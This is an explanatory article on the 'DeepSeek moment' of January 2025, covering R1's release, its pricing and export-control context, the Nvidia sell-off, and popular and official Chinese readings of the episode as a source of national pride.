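# The "DeepSeek moment": Chinese national pride after the release of DeepSeek-R1

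## The release of R1 and the market shock of January 2025

DeepSeek-R1 is an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. In the company's own tests, it solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, then the leading model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price for access to it. One week later Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the chips for training and running AI, lost more market value in a day than any company had before. Many people in China greeted R1 with national pride, and the game producer Feng Ji wrote that it might change the nation's destiny. Commentators soon called the episode the "DeepSeek moment", and have since extended the term to almost any cheap Chinese technical advance that surprises the United States.

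### DeepSeek and its model

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the eastern city of Hangzhou in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that uses machine learning to trade. Without outside investors, the lab could put research ahead of revenue. The company also acquired Nvidia A100 chips before Washington banned their sale to China. *DeepSeek*, a BBC News report by Wang and da Silva, gives estimates of 10,000 to 50,000 of these chips. Chinese media put the staff at fewer than 140.

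R1 is a reasoning model. Before answering a hard question, it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start over, whereas an ordinary chatbot of 2024 began its answer straight away. OpenAI had introduced the public to reasoning models with a preview of o1 in September 2024.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, its general-purpose model, and relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, two of the four fine-tuning stages used reinforcement learning, and in the other two the model learned to imitate example answers. R1 also kept V3's design, which lowers running costs by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at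 a time.

DeepSeek (2025) announced "performance on par with OpenAI-o1". In the company's technical report, R1 scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 75.7 percent. VentureBeat's description, "nearly matches", seems about right.

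For most users, the scores were probably the least important part of R1's appeal. R1 was free on DeepSeek's website and phone app, while OpenAI kept o1 for paying subscribers. Unlike o1, R1 also displayed its chain of reasoning, and many people enjoyed watching it work. *Reasoning Revealed* had already pointed out this difference in an earlier preview version of the model.

DeepSeek published the model's weights (its trained parameters) under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell them. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbade this for competing models. DeepSeek had itself used distillation to make six smaller models, which it released alongside R1. It rated the two largest as equal to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model.

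The price drew the most comment. Software companies reach a model through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it text, and they pay by the token, a fragment of a word. VentureBeat set the two companies' prices next to each other:

| US dollars per million tokens | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input (text sent to the model) | 0.55 | 15.00 |
| Output (text the model writes) | 2.19 | 60.00 |

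o1 was about 27 times as expensive as R1 for both input and output. The output price matters more for a reasoning model, because customers pay for the intermediate steps as well as the answer. A problem that took 10,000 tokens of output cost 60 cents with o1 and just over 2 cents with R1. These prices alone do not show what DeepSeek spent to build or run the model.

### Export controls and the Huawei precedent

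The low price would have caused a stir from any company, but coming from a Chinese one it also bore on a central US policy. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, to slow China's progress in AI and its military uses. The rules limited a chip's computing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections, and sold it to China legally until the US government tightened the limits in October 2023. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. Sun and Zhang (2025) write that the company evaded the restrictions by stockpiling such downgraded chips, but "evaded" is a strong word for buying chips while their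 sale was legal.

Chinese commentators had celebrated a defeat for US sanctions before R1. Washington put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in 2020 it cut the firm off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best phone chips. In late August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying what chip was inside. The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, a level of miniaturisation that US controls were supposed to keep out of SMIC's reach. State media declared that the sanctions had failed, and internet users made mock advertisements with Raimondo as Huawei's brand ambassador.

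R1 fitted the same story as Huawei's phone, including a quiet launch on a politically awkward date. But the phone contained a chip made in a Chinese factory, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on American-designed chips, which complicates any claim that R1 showed US export controls to be useless.

### From V3 to the top of the App Store

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, free and with open weights, and reported that the final training run cost $5.576 million. The release drew attention from specialists but hardly anyone else.

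R1 followed on Monday 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump began his second term as president. That same day, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing chaired by China's premier, Li Qiang. Gregory Allen, an AI expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Wang and da Silva that the release date was deliberate and that Beijing wanted the world to conclude "that export controls don't work". Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, called the release "obviously a psyops" in an interview for *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025). The article presents the flurry of Chinese models as an answer to Stargate, a plan for 500 billion dollars of AI data centres in the United States.

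The dates do not support the theory that DeepSeek timed its release to Stargate, at least for R1, because Trump presented the plan on 21 January, a day after the model came out. The inauguration is harder to rule out, since its date was known in advance. A more ordinary explanation is Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January. Chinese technology firms had reason to release their work before a holiday of at least a week, and MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba all released models in the same few weeks.

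For several days the news stayed mostly among people who work with AI. Sun and Zhang describe a launch "with little fanfare", and Wang and da Silva note that most people in China had not heard of DeepSeek until the following weekend. By 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's US store. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) places the peak of mainstream attention on that day, a week after the release. The date comes from press coverage, app rankings and the stock market rather than the study's own data, but the posts collected from the social network fit it. Groups close to AI research showed a small rise soon after 20 January, and groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until the 27th.

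### The sell-off of 27 January

Nvidia's shares closed at 142.62 dollars on Friday 24 January and at 118.42 dollars on Monday, a fall of 16.97 percent according to *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026). Some reports from that Monday give 16.86 percent, which matches a closing price of 118.58 dollars.

Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars in market value, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore; the lower closing price gives about 593 billion. Either figure was more than double the previous record, a loss of 279 billion also set by Nvidia, in September 2024. The loss was so large partly because Nvidia had just passed Apple as the most valuable company in the world, but it was also Nvidia's worst day in percentage terms since the pandemic panic of March 2020.

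Nusca (2025) reported double-digit falls at other chipmakers, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost about 3 percent. Shares in some electricity producers that had expected to supply new data centres fell by more than 20 percent. Apple and Meta, however, rose. Investors were therefore selling the companies that supply computing power for AI, rather than technology companies in general, and keeping some that might get to use that power more cheaply.

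They reasoned that Nvidia's share price rested on a forecast that technology companies would buy more of its chips every year, because better AI required ever more computing power. R1 seemed to contradict that premise. Wang and da Silva cite an estimate of 16,000 specialised chips for a leading Western model, whereas DeepSeek reported using roughly 2,000 chips of a weakened type. If that was enough, the big American buyers might already own more chips than they needed and might cut their orders. Nvidia might also struggle to charge so much for its best chips if second-best ones were good enough.

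R1's open weights made the shock worse, because a company that spends billions on a model has trouble earning the money back when customers can download a similar one for free. Share prices reflect profits expected many years ahead, so even a modest doubt about growth can lower them sharply. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns*, a report on Investing.com (2025), likewise attributed the fall to doubt about heavy investment in AI infrastructure.

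Investors learned almost nothing new about the technology that Monday. R1, its price and its test scores had been public for a week, and the V3 training cost figure for a month, but many more people were now talking about them.

### Would cheaper AI mean fewer chips?

Some people in the industry thought the sellers were wrong and that more efficient AI would increase demand for chips. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because engines that burned less coal were worth installing in more places. More efficient AI could likewise raise demand for chips, but only if use grows faster than efficiency, which the paradox does not guarantee. If a new method needs a tenth of the chips for each task, demand doubles when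 people run twenty times as many tasks and halves when they run only five times as many.

The optimists also had a more specific argument, based on reasoning models. These models use computing power every time they answer, and they often do better when they reason for longer, an effect engineers call test-time scaling. Nvidia praised R1 as "a perfect example" of this. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical point is sound, because a cheap reasoning model still needs a great many chips if millions of people use it. Ray Wang made a related argument to Lim, that models would keep growing more demanding and need large amounts of expensive computing power.

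Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent on 28 January, then lost most of that gain by the end of the week. They fell much further in April, when Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and did not pass their pre-crash price until June 2025. In October Nvidia became the first company worth 5 trillion dollars. Ehsan credits the recovery to buyers who decided that more efficient AI would increase demand for chips. That is plausible, though much else happened in those months that could have affected the price.

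Nvidia's sales are better evidence of demand for its chips than its share price is. The quarterly revenue it reported in November 2026 was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). R1 may have contributed little to that growth, but the collapse in orders feared by investors who sold in January 2025 did not happen.

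Nvidia's shares fell sharply in November 2026, in a month when investors worried about AI spending, an investigation involving the company's chief executive and reports of its chips reaching China. On 5 November the company lost more than 440 billion dollars, according to International Business Times' *Magnificent Seven Lost $1 Trillion in Tech Rout* (2026). On 20 November the shares fell 14 percent, at the end of a week in which the company lost about 900 billion, the largest one-week loss on record according to *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008* (Phillips, 2026). Those figures imply a loss of roughly 490 billion on 20 November, so the DeepSeek sell-off of 27 January 2025 remains the largest one-day loss.

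### The first American reactions

The most widely repeated phrase came from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump supporter, who wrote on X on 26 January that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union put the Sputnik satellite into orbit in 1957, before the United States had launched one, and the fright led Washington to create NASA and spend heavily on science education. The comparison described the mood of January 2025 well but was loose as history, because the Soviet Union had got there first, while DeepSeek had matched something that OpenAI already sold. Andreessen also admired R1, which he had called a "profound gift to the world" two days earlier.

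On the evening of the sell-off, Trump told Republican members of Congress in Florida that R1 should be "a wake-up call for our industries". He also welcomed the cheaper method, saying that American companies could use it too and get the same result for less money.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and welcomed the competition. He also promised much better models and insisted that computing power mattered more than ever, a view in line with OpenAI's role as a partner in Stargate. On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper reasoning model, and made a reasoning model free to use in ChatGPT for the first time.

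## The popular reading in China: an achievement that changes the nation's destiny

On 26 January 2025, the day before Nvidia's share price fell, Feng Ji wrote about DeepSeek on Weibo, a Chinese social network much like X. Feng co-founded the studio Game Science and produced *Black Myth: Wukong*, a worldwide hit in 2024. Bloomberg's *Chinese Cheer DeepSeek as Tech Victory in Face of US Curbs* translates the post's central sentence as "DeepSeek may be a technology achievement that can change a nation's fortune".

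Feng gave six reasons: R1 was powerful, cheap, open source, free, connected to the web and domestic. The first five describe a useful product, and only the last concerns China. Feng emphasized everyday use, and the patriotic part was brief and happy. "Such a stunning breakthrough comes from a pure Chinese company," Feng wrote.

People in mainland China had particular reason to welcome a free and capable chatbot because they could not easily use the American ones. Bloomberg noted that DeepSeek was many people's first encounter with AI this advanced. Some were in awe of its essays and stories, and others described it as a therapist or a close friend. Americans had a similar experience when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Part of the excitement in January 2025 was probably the same surprise two years later, and it is hard to separate from pride that the model was Chinese.

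### The word guoyun

Feng called an achievement of this size "guoyun-level". Guoyun joins the characters for "state" and "fortune". In *DeepSeek and Destiny*, the writer and podcaster Afra traces the idea to traditional cosmology, which tied the fate of the state to the movements of the heavens and the rise and fall of dynasties. Emperors employed astrologers to read guoyun. Afra associated the word with costume dramas about imperial China until it began appearing in her social media feeds.

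Chinese leaders had already used the word more soberly. Xi Jinping told the country's leading scientists in May 2018 that "reform concerns national destiny", and that science and technology needed continuous reform more than any other field. A 2024 *People's Daily* article on Xi's thought applied the same word to confidence in Chinese culture. Guoyun here means something like the country's long-run strength, which depends on policy and effort rather than astrology. So Feng's term sounded grand and slightly old-fashioned, but it was also politically safe.

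The older meaning also returned, half in jest. Afra reports that the most popular use of DeepSeek on Chinese social media was fortune-telling based on a person's date and hour of birth, under the tag "AI mysticism". During the New Year holiday, feng shui masters travelled to Liang Wenfeng's ancestral home in Guangdong province to study how its position might explain his success.

Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the internet security company Qihoo 360, took up the theme more combatively, placing DeepSeek in an "AI Avengers Team" against American dominance. Headline writers mostly turned Feng's claim into a question, such as "can it really change the nation's destiny?" Others dropped the doubt, including Afra, who describes Feng as "declaring" what the post had only called possible. By Monday evening, four of the ten most popular topics on Weibo were about DeepSeek, according to The New York Times'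 *Inside China, DeepSeek Provides a National Mic Drop Moment*, and people in China were calling the episode Silicon Valley's "darkest hour".

### The argument behind the slogan

Qiu Lin of the Chinese University of Hong Kong made the enthusiasts' case most fully in *DeepSeek: A Hammer That Pries Open the Old Order* (2025). Qiu compares R1 to the hammer in Apple's "1984" advertisement, which a young woman throws through a screen that has mesmerized a crowd. Qiu sees DeepSeek as a victory of the weak over the strong, because it came from a country under a technology blockade, and of the few over the many, because a small, young team had challenged the giants of global capital. Qiu also argues that DeepSeek showed a laboratory could find an alternative to piling up computing power, and that its openness undercut Western prejudice.

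Weibo users made similar claims. WNM, a website that followed the discussion, translated one comment that read "Chinese wisdom" and another describing China "emerging as the rule-maker" in a new era of AI for everyone. Many users also concluded, as the retired newspaper editor Hu Xijin argued, that US sanctions had failed.

The popular argument is roughly that AI will decide which countries are rich and powerful, and that DeepSeek showed China can reach the front. In this account, the United States led in AI because it had more money and better chips, and it was trying to keep the chips from China. DeepSeek matched the American leader with less of both, so ingenuity can make up for what China lacks, and China has plenty of ingenuity.

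The last step of the argument is the weakest. R1 roughly equalled a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, which showed that a Chinese company could catch up quickly, but not that one could get ahead and stay there. The argument also depends on cleverness having made up for a lack of money and chips, when DeepSeek may have needed a fair amount of both. Still, Feng's "may be" was reasonable in January 2025. Anyone who believed the first premise, as many people in Silicon Valley did, had good reason to think a narrower gap in AI was important news for China.

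### Why it caught on

Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers humiliated their country for a century, starting with the Opium Wars. *Narrating DeepSeek to the Self and the Other* (Lupano, 2025) connects this "century of humiliation" to Xi's promise of a national rejuvenation that will restore China to its rightful place. Technology is a large part of this story. Afra recalls textbooks that presented Qian Xuesen's missiles as part of the nation "standing up again", and she sees Yuan Longping's hybrid rice as a rebuttal to the belief that China could not innovate. In her view, American chip controls, the attempt to ban TikTok and the investigations of Chinese scientists revived the sense of humiliation.

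The charge of copying hurt in a more personal way. For decades foreigners had described Chinese companies as imitators or thieves of Western inventions. Liang had spoken about this before R1, when an interviewer asked why an earlier DeepSeek model had surprised Silicon Valley. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), he replied that such innovations appeared in the United States every day, and that Americans were surprised because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator and not just a follower.

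Afra finds the same longing in *Illumine Lingao*, a collaborative online novel in which modern engineers travel back to the late Ming dynasty with industrial equipment, build up southern China and set out to dominate the world. The book has a following among the "Industrial Party", a loose group of engineers and programmers who see technology as the route to national greatness. Afra notes that other Chinese readers find it embarrassingly nationalistic and that much of the technology industry has never heard of it.

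These resentments were years old, so they alone cannot explain why the outburst came that week. The New York Times points to a stagnating economy and a discouraged technology industry, for which DeepSeek was a rare piece of good news. Afra also points to Covid. During the lockdowns she did not see her parents for two years, and a cousin had a breakdown after three months shut in a university dormitory. She thinks talk of national destiny was "therapeutic" because it made the bad years part of a story that ends well. Her interpretation is personal and hard to test. Hardship can also make people cynical about such stories, and Afra remembers that many Chinese wanted to emigrate at the time.

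Other events that season reinforced this reading. In mid-January, Americans who feared losing TikTok had joined the Chinese app Xiaohongshu in large numbers, to the delight of its users. On 28 January, Lunar New Year's Eve, humanoid robots from the Hangzhou company Unitree danced in the televised Spring Festival Gala. The animated film *Ne Zha 2* opened over the holiday and later overtook *Inside Out 2* as the highest-grossing animated film ever, helped partly by patriotic ticket-buyers. Xinmin Weekly put all this into one national story, in which technology and the arts were part of the same flourishing and China was changing from a culture that others explained into one that defined the rules.

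### Pride among open-source engineers

Chinese programmers had their own reasons to be proud. The best-known account of them comes from Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at the code-sharing site GitHub. In the passage Afra quotes, Xu describes a "zeal" for open source among Chinese engineers. Xu says most are thrilled when a foreign company, especially one from Silicon Valley, uses their software, and that they will fix bugs for the company day and night without pay, "all for the validation and approval."

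Xu says the engineers' zeal comes from knowing that people in the West assume everything in China is stolen, and that Chinese firms have taken a great deal of free foreign software. The engineers want to make something good enough for foreigners to take in return. Xu calls this "some nationalism, some engineering pride". He recommends starting there to understand why DeepSeek gives its models away, and rejects the theories that the company was mocking Trump's inauguration or betting against Nvidia's shares.

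Xu also discussed this kind of pride in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. There is a tension in it, because an engineer who wants Silicon Valley's approval still treats Silicon Valley as the judge. Nationalists celebrated R1 as a sign of independence from America, while the programmers were celebrating that Americans had downloaded their colleagues' work.

Xu's later history, *Chinese Open Source*, traces the engineers' culture to well before DeepSeek. Large Chinese enterprises began trying the free operating system Linux in the mid to late 1990s. The first major chapter started at the online retailer Alibaba, with engineers trying to solve hard problems for their company rather than with a "grand government proclamation." This makes it less likely that the pride of 2025 was simply something officials had taught people to feel. But Xu was describing Chinese engineers in general,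 which can only suggest what motivated the people at DeepSeek.

### Jokes, forgeries and doubts

Much of the celebration was funny. The DeepSeek answer that spread furthest in China explained why Nvidia's shares had plunged. It listed six causes, including interest-rate expectations and the company's high valuation, and concluded that the fall had "nothing to do with DeepSeek". Hu was among those who posted it. On 29 January, Hu asked the chatbot about the suspicion that DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's technology. According to Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'*, it compared the charge to accusing pupils of copying when they had stayed up all night solving the problems themselves.

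Users also had the model write about world politics. WNM describes a widely shared essay, *On the Rigidity and Fragility of America*, that compared the United States with fallen empires. Chatbots will usually write such an essay on request, so it is better evidence of what people wanted to read than of the technology's analytical ability.

On New Year's Eve a forged reply to Feng began to circulate under Liang's name, and many people believed it was real. The forger, writing as Liang, said that DeepSeek had only stood on the shoulders of giants and added "a few more screws" to the edifice of Chinese AI. According to the reply, the nation's real destiny lay with a few stubborn fools who were building bridges to the future, "using code as bricks and algorithms as steel". Liang himself stayed silent. Afra notes that the text has little in common with the aggressive patriotism of China's "wolf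 warrior" diplomats, and suggests that readers shared it because they hoped their engineers were like the man it portrayed.

Three weeks later, on 19 February, the website of the *People's Daily* published a commentary on the "six little dragons of Hangzhou", a group of young technology firms that includes DeepSeek. In Lupano's translation, their staff use "codes as bricks and tiles" and "algorithms as steel bars" to build "a bridge to the future". The forgery uses the same images in the same order. The commentator may have copied it, or both writers may have used a line already in circulation. Stock phrases spread easily in those weeks. For example, the chatbot's answer to Hu about homework also mentioned the shoulders of giants. The close resemblance suggests that popular and official writing about DeepSeek drew on the same stock of phrases.

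A stoical letter to staff attributed to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spread from 28 January. The Taiwan FactCheck Center traced it, and Nvidia confirmed that it was fake. In March, a popular post claimed that DeepSeek succeeded because Chinese characters compress meaning so well that they save 30 percent of the computing. The center rejected this claim too. DeepSeek's competitors also train on Chinese text, and fitting more meaning into fewer characters does not give a model that kind of advantage.

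Even amid the patriotic mood, the mainstream Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly printed a sharply skeptical question written by DeepSeek's own chatbot. Journalists had asked the chatbot to play a reporter and put one question to Liang. It asked him to admit that the company's low costs came from cheap computing power his hedge fund had bought early, not from better algorithms. The magazine remarked that this question covered almost the whole controversy over DeepSeek.

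### How far the mood spread

Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) quotes ordinary people who felt this pride. Chen Jianuo, who worked at a magazine in Beijing, was proud that DeepSeek was popular overseas, and Leo Li, a student, was happy that a Chinese company could match Meta and OpenAI. Reuters compared the reaction to the one Huawei's phone received in 2023.

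For *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 86,008 Weibo posts and kept 59,679 after removing unusable ones. They trained a language model on 10,000 hand-labelled posts to sort the posts by sentiment. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same title, 46.3 percent were positive, 39.6 percent neutral and 14.0 percent negative.

The model labelled 82 percent of posts correctly, so the gap between positive and neutral is uncertain. The lead of positive over negative is much more reliable, because the errors could reverse it only if almost all of them were negative posts marked as positive.

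The topics of the posts support the idea that people saw DeepSeek as a national matter. Posts about DeepSeek often discussed self-reliance, industrial transformation and rivalry with the United States, whereas earlier discussions of ChatGPT dealt more with education, writing and productivity. A comparison of Weibo and X in the Chinese journal *Information Science* (2025) also found that users of the two networks discussed different topics, including when they wrote about technical progress, policy and risk. Neither finding measures how strongly people felt.

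Posts peaked on 27 January, at 2,309, and again on 19 March, at 1,989. OwnYourAI links the second peak to Weibo's decision to build DeepSeek into its own search tool, so a new feature drew almost as many posts as the shock to Wall Street. A post praising the search results would count as positive, as would one announcing the end of American supremacy. The 46.3 percent therefore measures goodwill towards DeepSeek, only part of which is national pride.

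Censorship is a bigger problem because Weibo removes political posts and its users know this, so any collection of posts lacks both what the censors deleted and what people decided not to write. It was safe to praise DeepSeek, but it may not have been safe to mock the patriots. Researchers cannot estimate the missing posts from the ones that remain. People who rarely post about technology or politics also hardly appear in the data.

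A reader of Afra's essay who lives in China had seen "only very limited evidence of increased optimism on the ground" and wondered whether the change extended beyond technology circles. The reader also cited the historian Xu Jilin, who thinks young Chinese people care more about the practical side of daily life than about grand theories. The reader admitted to seeing only "a sliver" of the country, but two proud interviewees can't show how widespread the mood was either. The safest conclusion is that the enthusiasm was real and very visible online, but that nobody has shown how many people shared it or whether it made them more hopeful about their own lives.

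### From destiny to fan fiction

Talk of "guoyun" continued after the holiday. On 19 December 2025 the organisers of an annual review of the Chinese language named "DeepSeek" the domestic word of the year. A state language-research centre helps run the review, so the choice was partly official. In its report on the choice, Xinmin Weekly quoted people in the industry who thought that DeepSeek's "guoyun-level" influence was still underestimated. Feng wrote about Chinese AI again in February 2026, in a post praising Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

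By then many young people were enjoying DeepSeek in a different way. *When DeepSeek Becomes a Subculture* (2026), an essay on the technology site TMTPost, describes characters that fans have based on the company's whale logo. "Whale girl" wears a maid's outfit and eats a lot while doing little work, a joke about a model that uses up tokens. "Teacher D" is a gentle, devoted man in a suit and whale headphones. Fans draw them, dress up as them and add them to video games. The Standard's *Alleged old account of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng draws online attention* reported that internet users also flocked to an old Weibo account, full of photographs of Tibet, that was rumoured to be Liang's.

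The TMTPost essay still counts DeepSeek as the pride of Chinese AI, but it attributes fans' affection mainly to the company's apparent indifference to money. DeepSeek kept cutting its prices and did almost no marketing, while rivals spent more than a billion yuan each on New Year giveaways. After an outage of about five hours in October 2026, the company refunded a full week of charges, and users joked that they could never repay the kindness of "Saint Liang". These fans see DeepSeek as a young dragon-slayer on their side against big business, including many Chinese companies. They quarrelled most fiercely in the summer of 2026, over whether whale girl or Teacher D was the true DeepSeek, and the dispute died down only after Teacher D's creator deleted the drawings and left the fandom.

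## The official reading: a success of the whole country and a gift to the world

Communist Party officials began writing about DeepSeek soon after the public did, but more cautiously. On 28 January 2025, Lunar New Year's Eve, the party's publicity department in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, wrote a commentary for its account on the messaging app WeChat. Pekingnology's *Official provincial commentary on DeepSeek* (2025) contains a full English translation, made the next day.

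The account has more standing than most provincial outlets. Xi Jinping ran Zhejiang from 2002 to 2007, and in November 2022 the account published a widely shared article arguing that people should come before epidemic control, just before China abandoned its Covid restrictions. Still, the authors were provincial officials, not the national leadership.

They began by praising R1's low cost. They gave the training cost that DeepSeek had reported for V3 as R1's, and said it was less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on an earlier model, GPT-4o. They wrote that US export rules had kept the best chips from DeepSeek, so the company took "a different path" and made up for weaker chips with better design. They explained the technical difference by saying that OpenAI floods its models with data while DeepSeek sorts the data first, which is probably a confused description of how V3 uses only part of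 the model at a time. They also praised DeepSeek for sharing its work with researchers everywhere while some foreign companies closed their models to maximise profit.

Feng Ji could have agreed with all of that, but the officials then told readers to calm down. They complained that Chinese discussion of technology swings between boasts that China is "light-years ahead" and despair that it is "decades behind". No country leads in every field, they wrote, just as the fingers of a hand are not all the same length. This was a mild rebuke to the enthusiasts, two days after Feng's post about the nation's destiny. The officials ended by promoting Zhejiang as a good place for long-term investment.

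### The People's Daily at home and in Italian

The national party newspaper took longer to comment. Lupano searched the website of the *People's Daily* and its Italian edition for "DeepSeek" over two months in early 2025. She found 27 commentaries in Chinese, about 65,000 characters, and 15 articles in Italian, about 5,200 words. She used software to pick out terms that were unusually common compared with a large sample of the Chinese web, then read the passages around them.

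The first Chinese commentary to name DeepSeek appeared on 6 February, ten days after Nvidia's share price crashed. The Italian edition had published its first article on 31 January. The New Year holiday may explain much of the delay. Lupano collected only commentaries in Chinese, so the website could have carried news reports earlier.

That first commentary was also the most excited. It described a "storm of surprise" around the world, briefly discussed the technology and DeepSeek's talented staff, and quoted prominent admirers. Lupano found nothing like it in the other 26. The terms that stood out most in the set were "Chinese-style modernisation" and "non-state economy", and commentators mainly used DeepSeek as an example of what private companies could do for the country. They said almost nothing about Liang, whom foreign journalists were eagerly profiling. One commentator wrote on 18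 February that the episode showed the Chinese people could lead the world in the most advanced technology. A month later, another credited the Party with mastering the "key" to innovation.

Liang's hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek, so it is not obvious how much credit the Party deserves. The Party has a better claim to credit for the universities that trained the engineers. In *How China Propels Global AI Innovation*, an interview with the paper's overseas edition, Yao (2025) divided the credit more evenly between DeepSeek's team and the conditions for innovation that China had created.

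The commentators called present-day China a "major country" (*da guo*) that had yet to become a "strong country" (*qiang guo*, often translated as "powerhouse"). Lupano thinks this wording plays down China's ambitions and also helps justify the Party's continued rule, because the goal is still ahead.

The coverage for Italian readers was bolder. It described "record results" that had shaken the "invincibility" of the American technology industry, and said Nvidia had acknowledged DeepSeek's prowess by adding its models to Nvidia's own platforms. Lupano counts "invincibility" as a war metaphor and concludes that official media are more measured at home than abroad. That may be right, but the two sets of articles are hard to compare because the Italian edition ran so few opinion pieces that she added news reports. Any report on Nvidia's record loss would probably mention a "sharp decline". Only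 two journalists regularly sign the Italian articles, so some of the tone may be their own.

### Little dragons and high fences

Commentators often presented DeepSeek as one of the "six little dragons of Hangzhou". The name began online and echoes the "four little dragons", the Chinese term for the fast-growing economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The other five are the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, the brain-computer interface company BrainCo, the design software company Manycore, and Game Science, Feng's own studio. The grouping was useful to officials because six successes in the same city look more like the result of good government than a single success, which might be luck. That inference is weaker because people grouped the six only after they had become famous.

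The commentary of 18 February credited these companies with "technological equality" (*jishu pingquan*), the idea that advanced technology should be cheap and open to all. It cited DeepSeek's open model, Unitree's affordable robots and the patients who might benefit from BrainCo's devices, and described the companies' papers and products as "public goods". An economist could accept that label for R1's weights, because anyone can copy them without depriving anyone else, but it does not fit the robots, which Unitree sells.

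The Chinese commentators contrasted technological equality with the "small yard, high fence", which in Washington means guarding a few important technologies very strictly. Lupano traces this policy back to the Obama administration. The commentators used the phrase as a reproach, and applied it to OpenAI's closed models as well as to US government policy. But OpenAI's closed models are quite different from the government's policy. OpenAI keeps its models closed to American competitors too, while Meta, also American, had been publishing the weights of its models for years.

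China, by contrast, was an "empowering" country that helped poorer ones to develop. Lupano points out that the verbs in these passages always have China promoting, helping and enabling, while the developing world receives. This wording is in tension with Beijing's claim that China is itself a member of the Global South.

### What Beijing wanted from entrepreneurs

China's leaders had noticed DeepSeek before most of the public. CGTN's *Chinese premier chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) confirms that Premier Li Qiang held his meeting on 20 January, and a state television report translated by Geopolitechs names Liang among the nine speakers, who also included a banker, a librarian and a champion gymnast. DeepSeek released R1 at around noon that day and the meeting took place in the afternoon, so officials must have invited Liang because of earlier work such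 as V3, unless they knew R1 was coming.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) treated the invitation as political recognition that could bring investment but also burdens, such as a "golden share", a small state holding with special powers over a company. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, had attended the equivalent meeting a year earlier. The head of MiniMax attended in January 2026. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* described the CEO as only the second guest from an AI company, evidently not counting Baidu.

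On 17 February Liang attended Xi's symposium with private entrepreneurs in the Great Hall of the People. Reuters' *China's Xi holds rare meet with business leaders amid US tech rivalry* (2025) cited two people familiar with the meeting who confirmed his attendance, and Fortune (2025) also reported that he was there, citing video footage and other media reports. Six executives gave speeches, including Ren Zhengfei of Huawei and Wang Xingxing of Unitree. Liang did not speak, and Xinhua's official account, *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), mentions neither him nor DeepSeek.

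Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was the guest people had most wondered about. After Ma criticised China's financial regulation in a 2020 speech, the authorities stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant, from selling shares to the public, then cracked down on the wider technology industry. By 2025 the economy was slowing and the United States was trying to hold back Chinese technology. By official estimates, private companies accounted for more than 60 percent of China's output and 70 percent of its technical innovation. "The government has no choice but to support them," Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Reuters.

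In effect, Xi offered the entrepreneurs a bargain. According to Xinhua, he promised fairer access to markets, easier finance, action on unpaid bills and a campaign against arbitrary fines and inspections. In return, companies should innovate independently, obey the law, give back to society and love their country. A *People's Daily* commentator later added that "spiritual wealth" lasts longer than material wealth. Lupano describes the deal as co-optation in exchange for public support. DeepSeek was a convenient model for it because its research was ambitious and its founder, unlike Ma, avoided publicity. Investors also took the guest list seriously, and Baidu's shares fell more than 8 percent after its top executives were not seen in the pictures.

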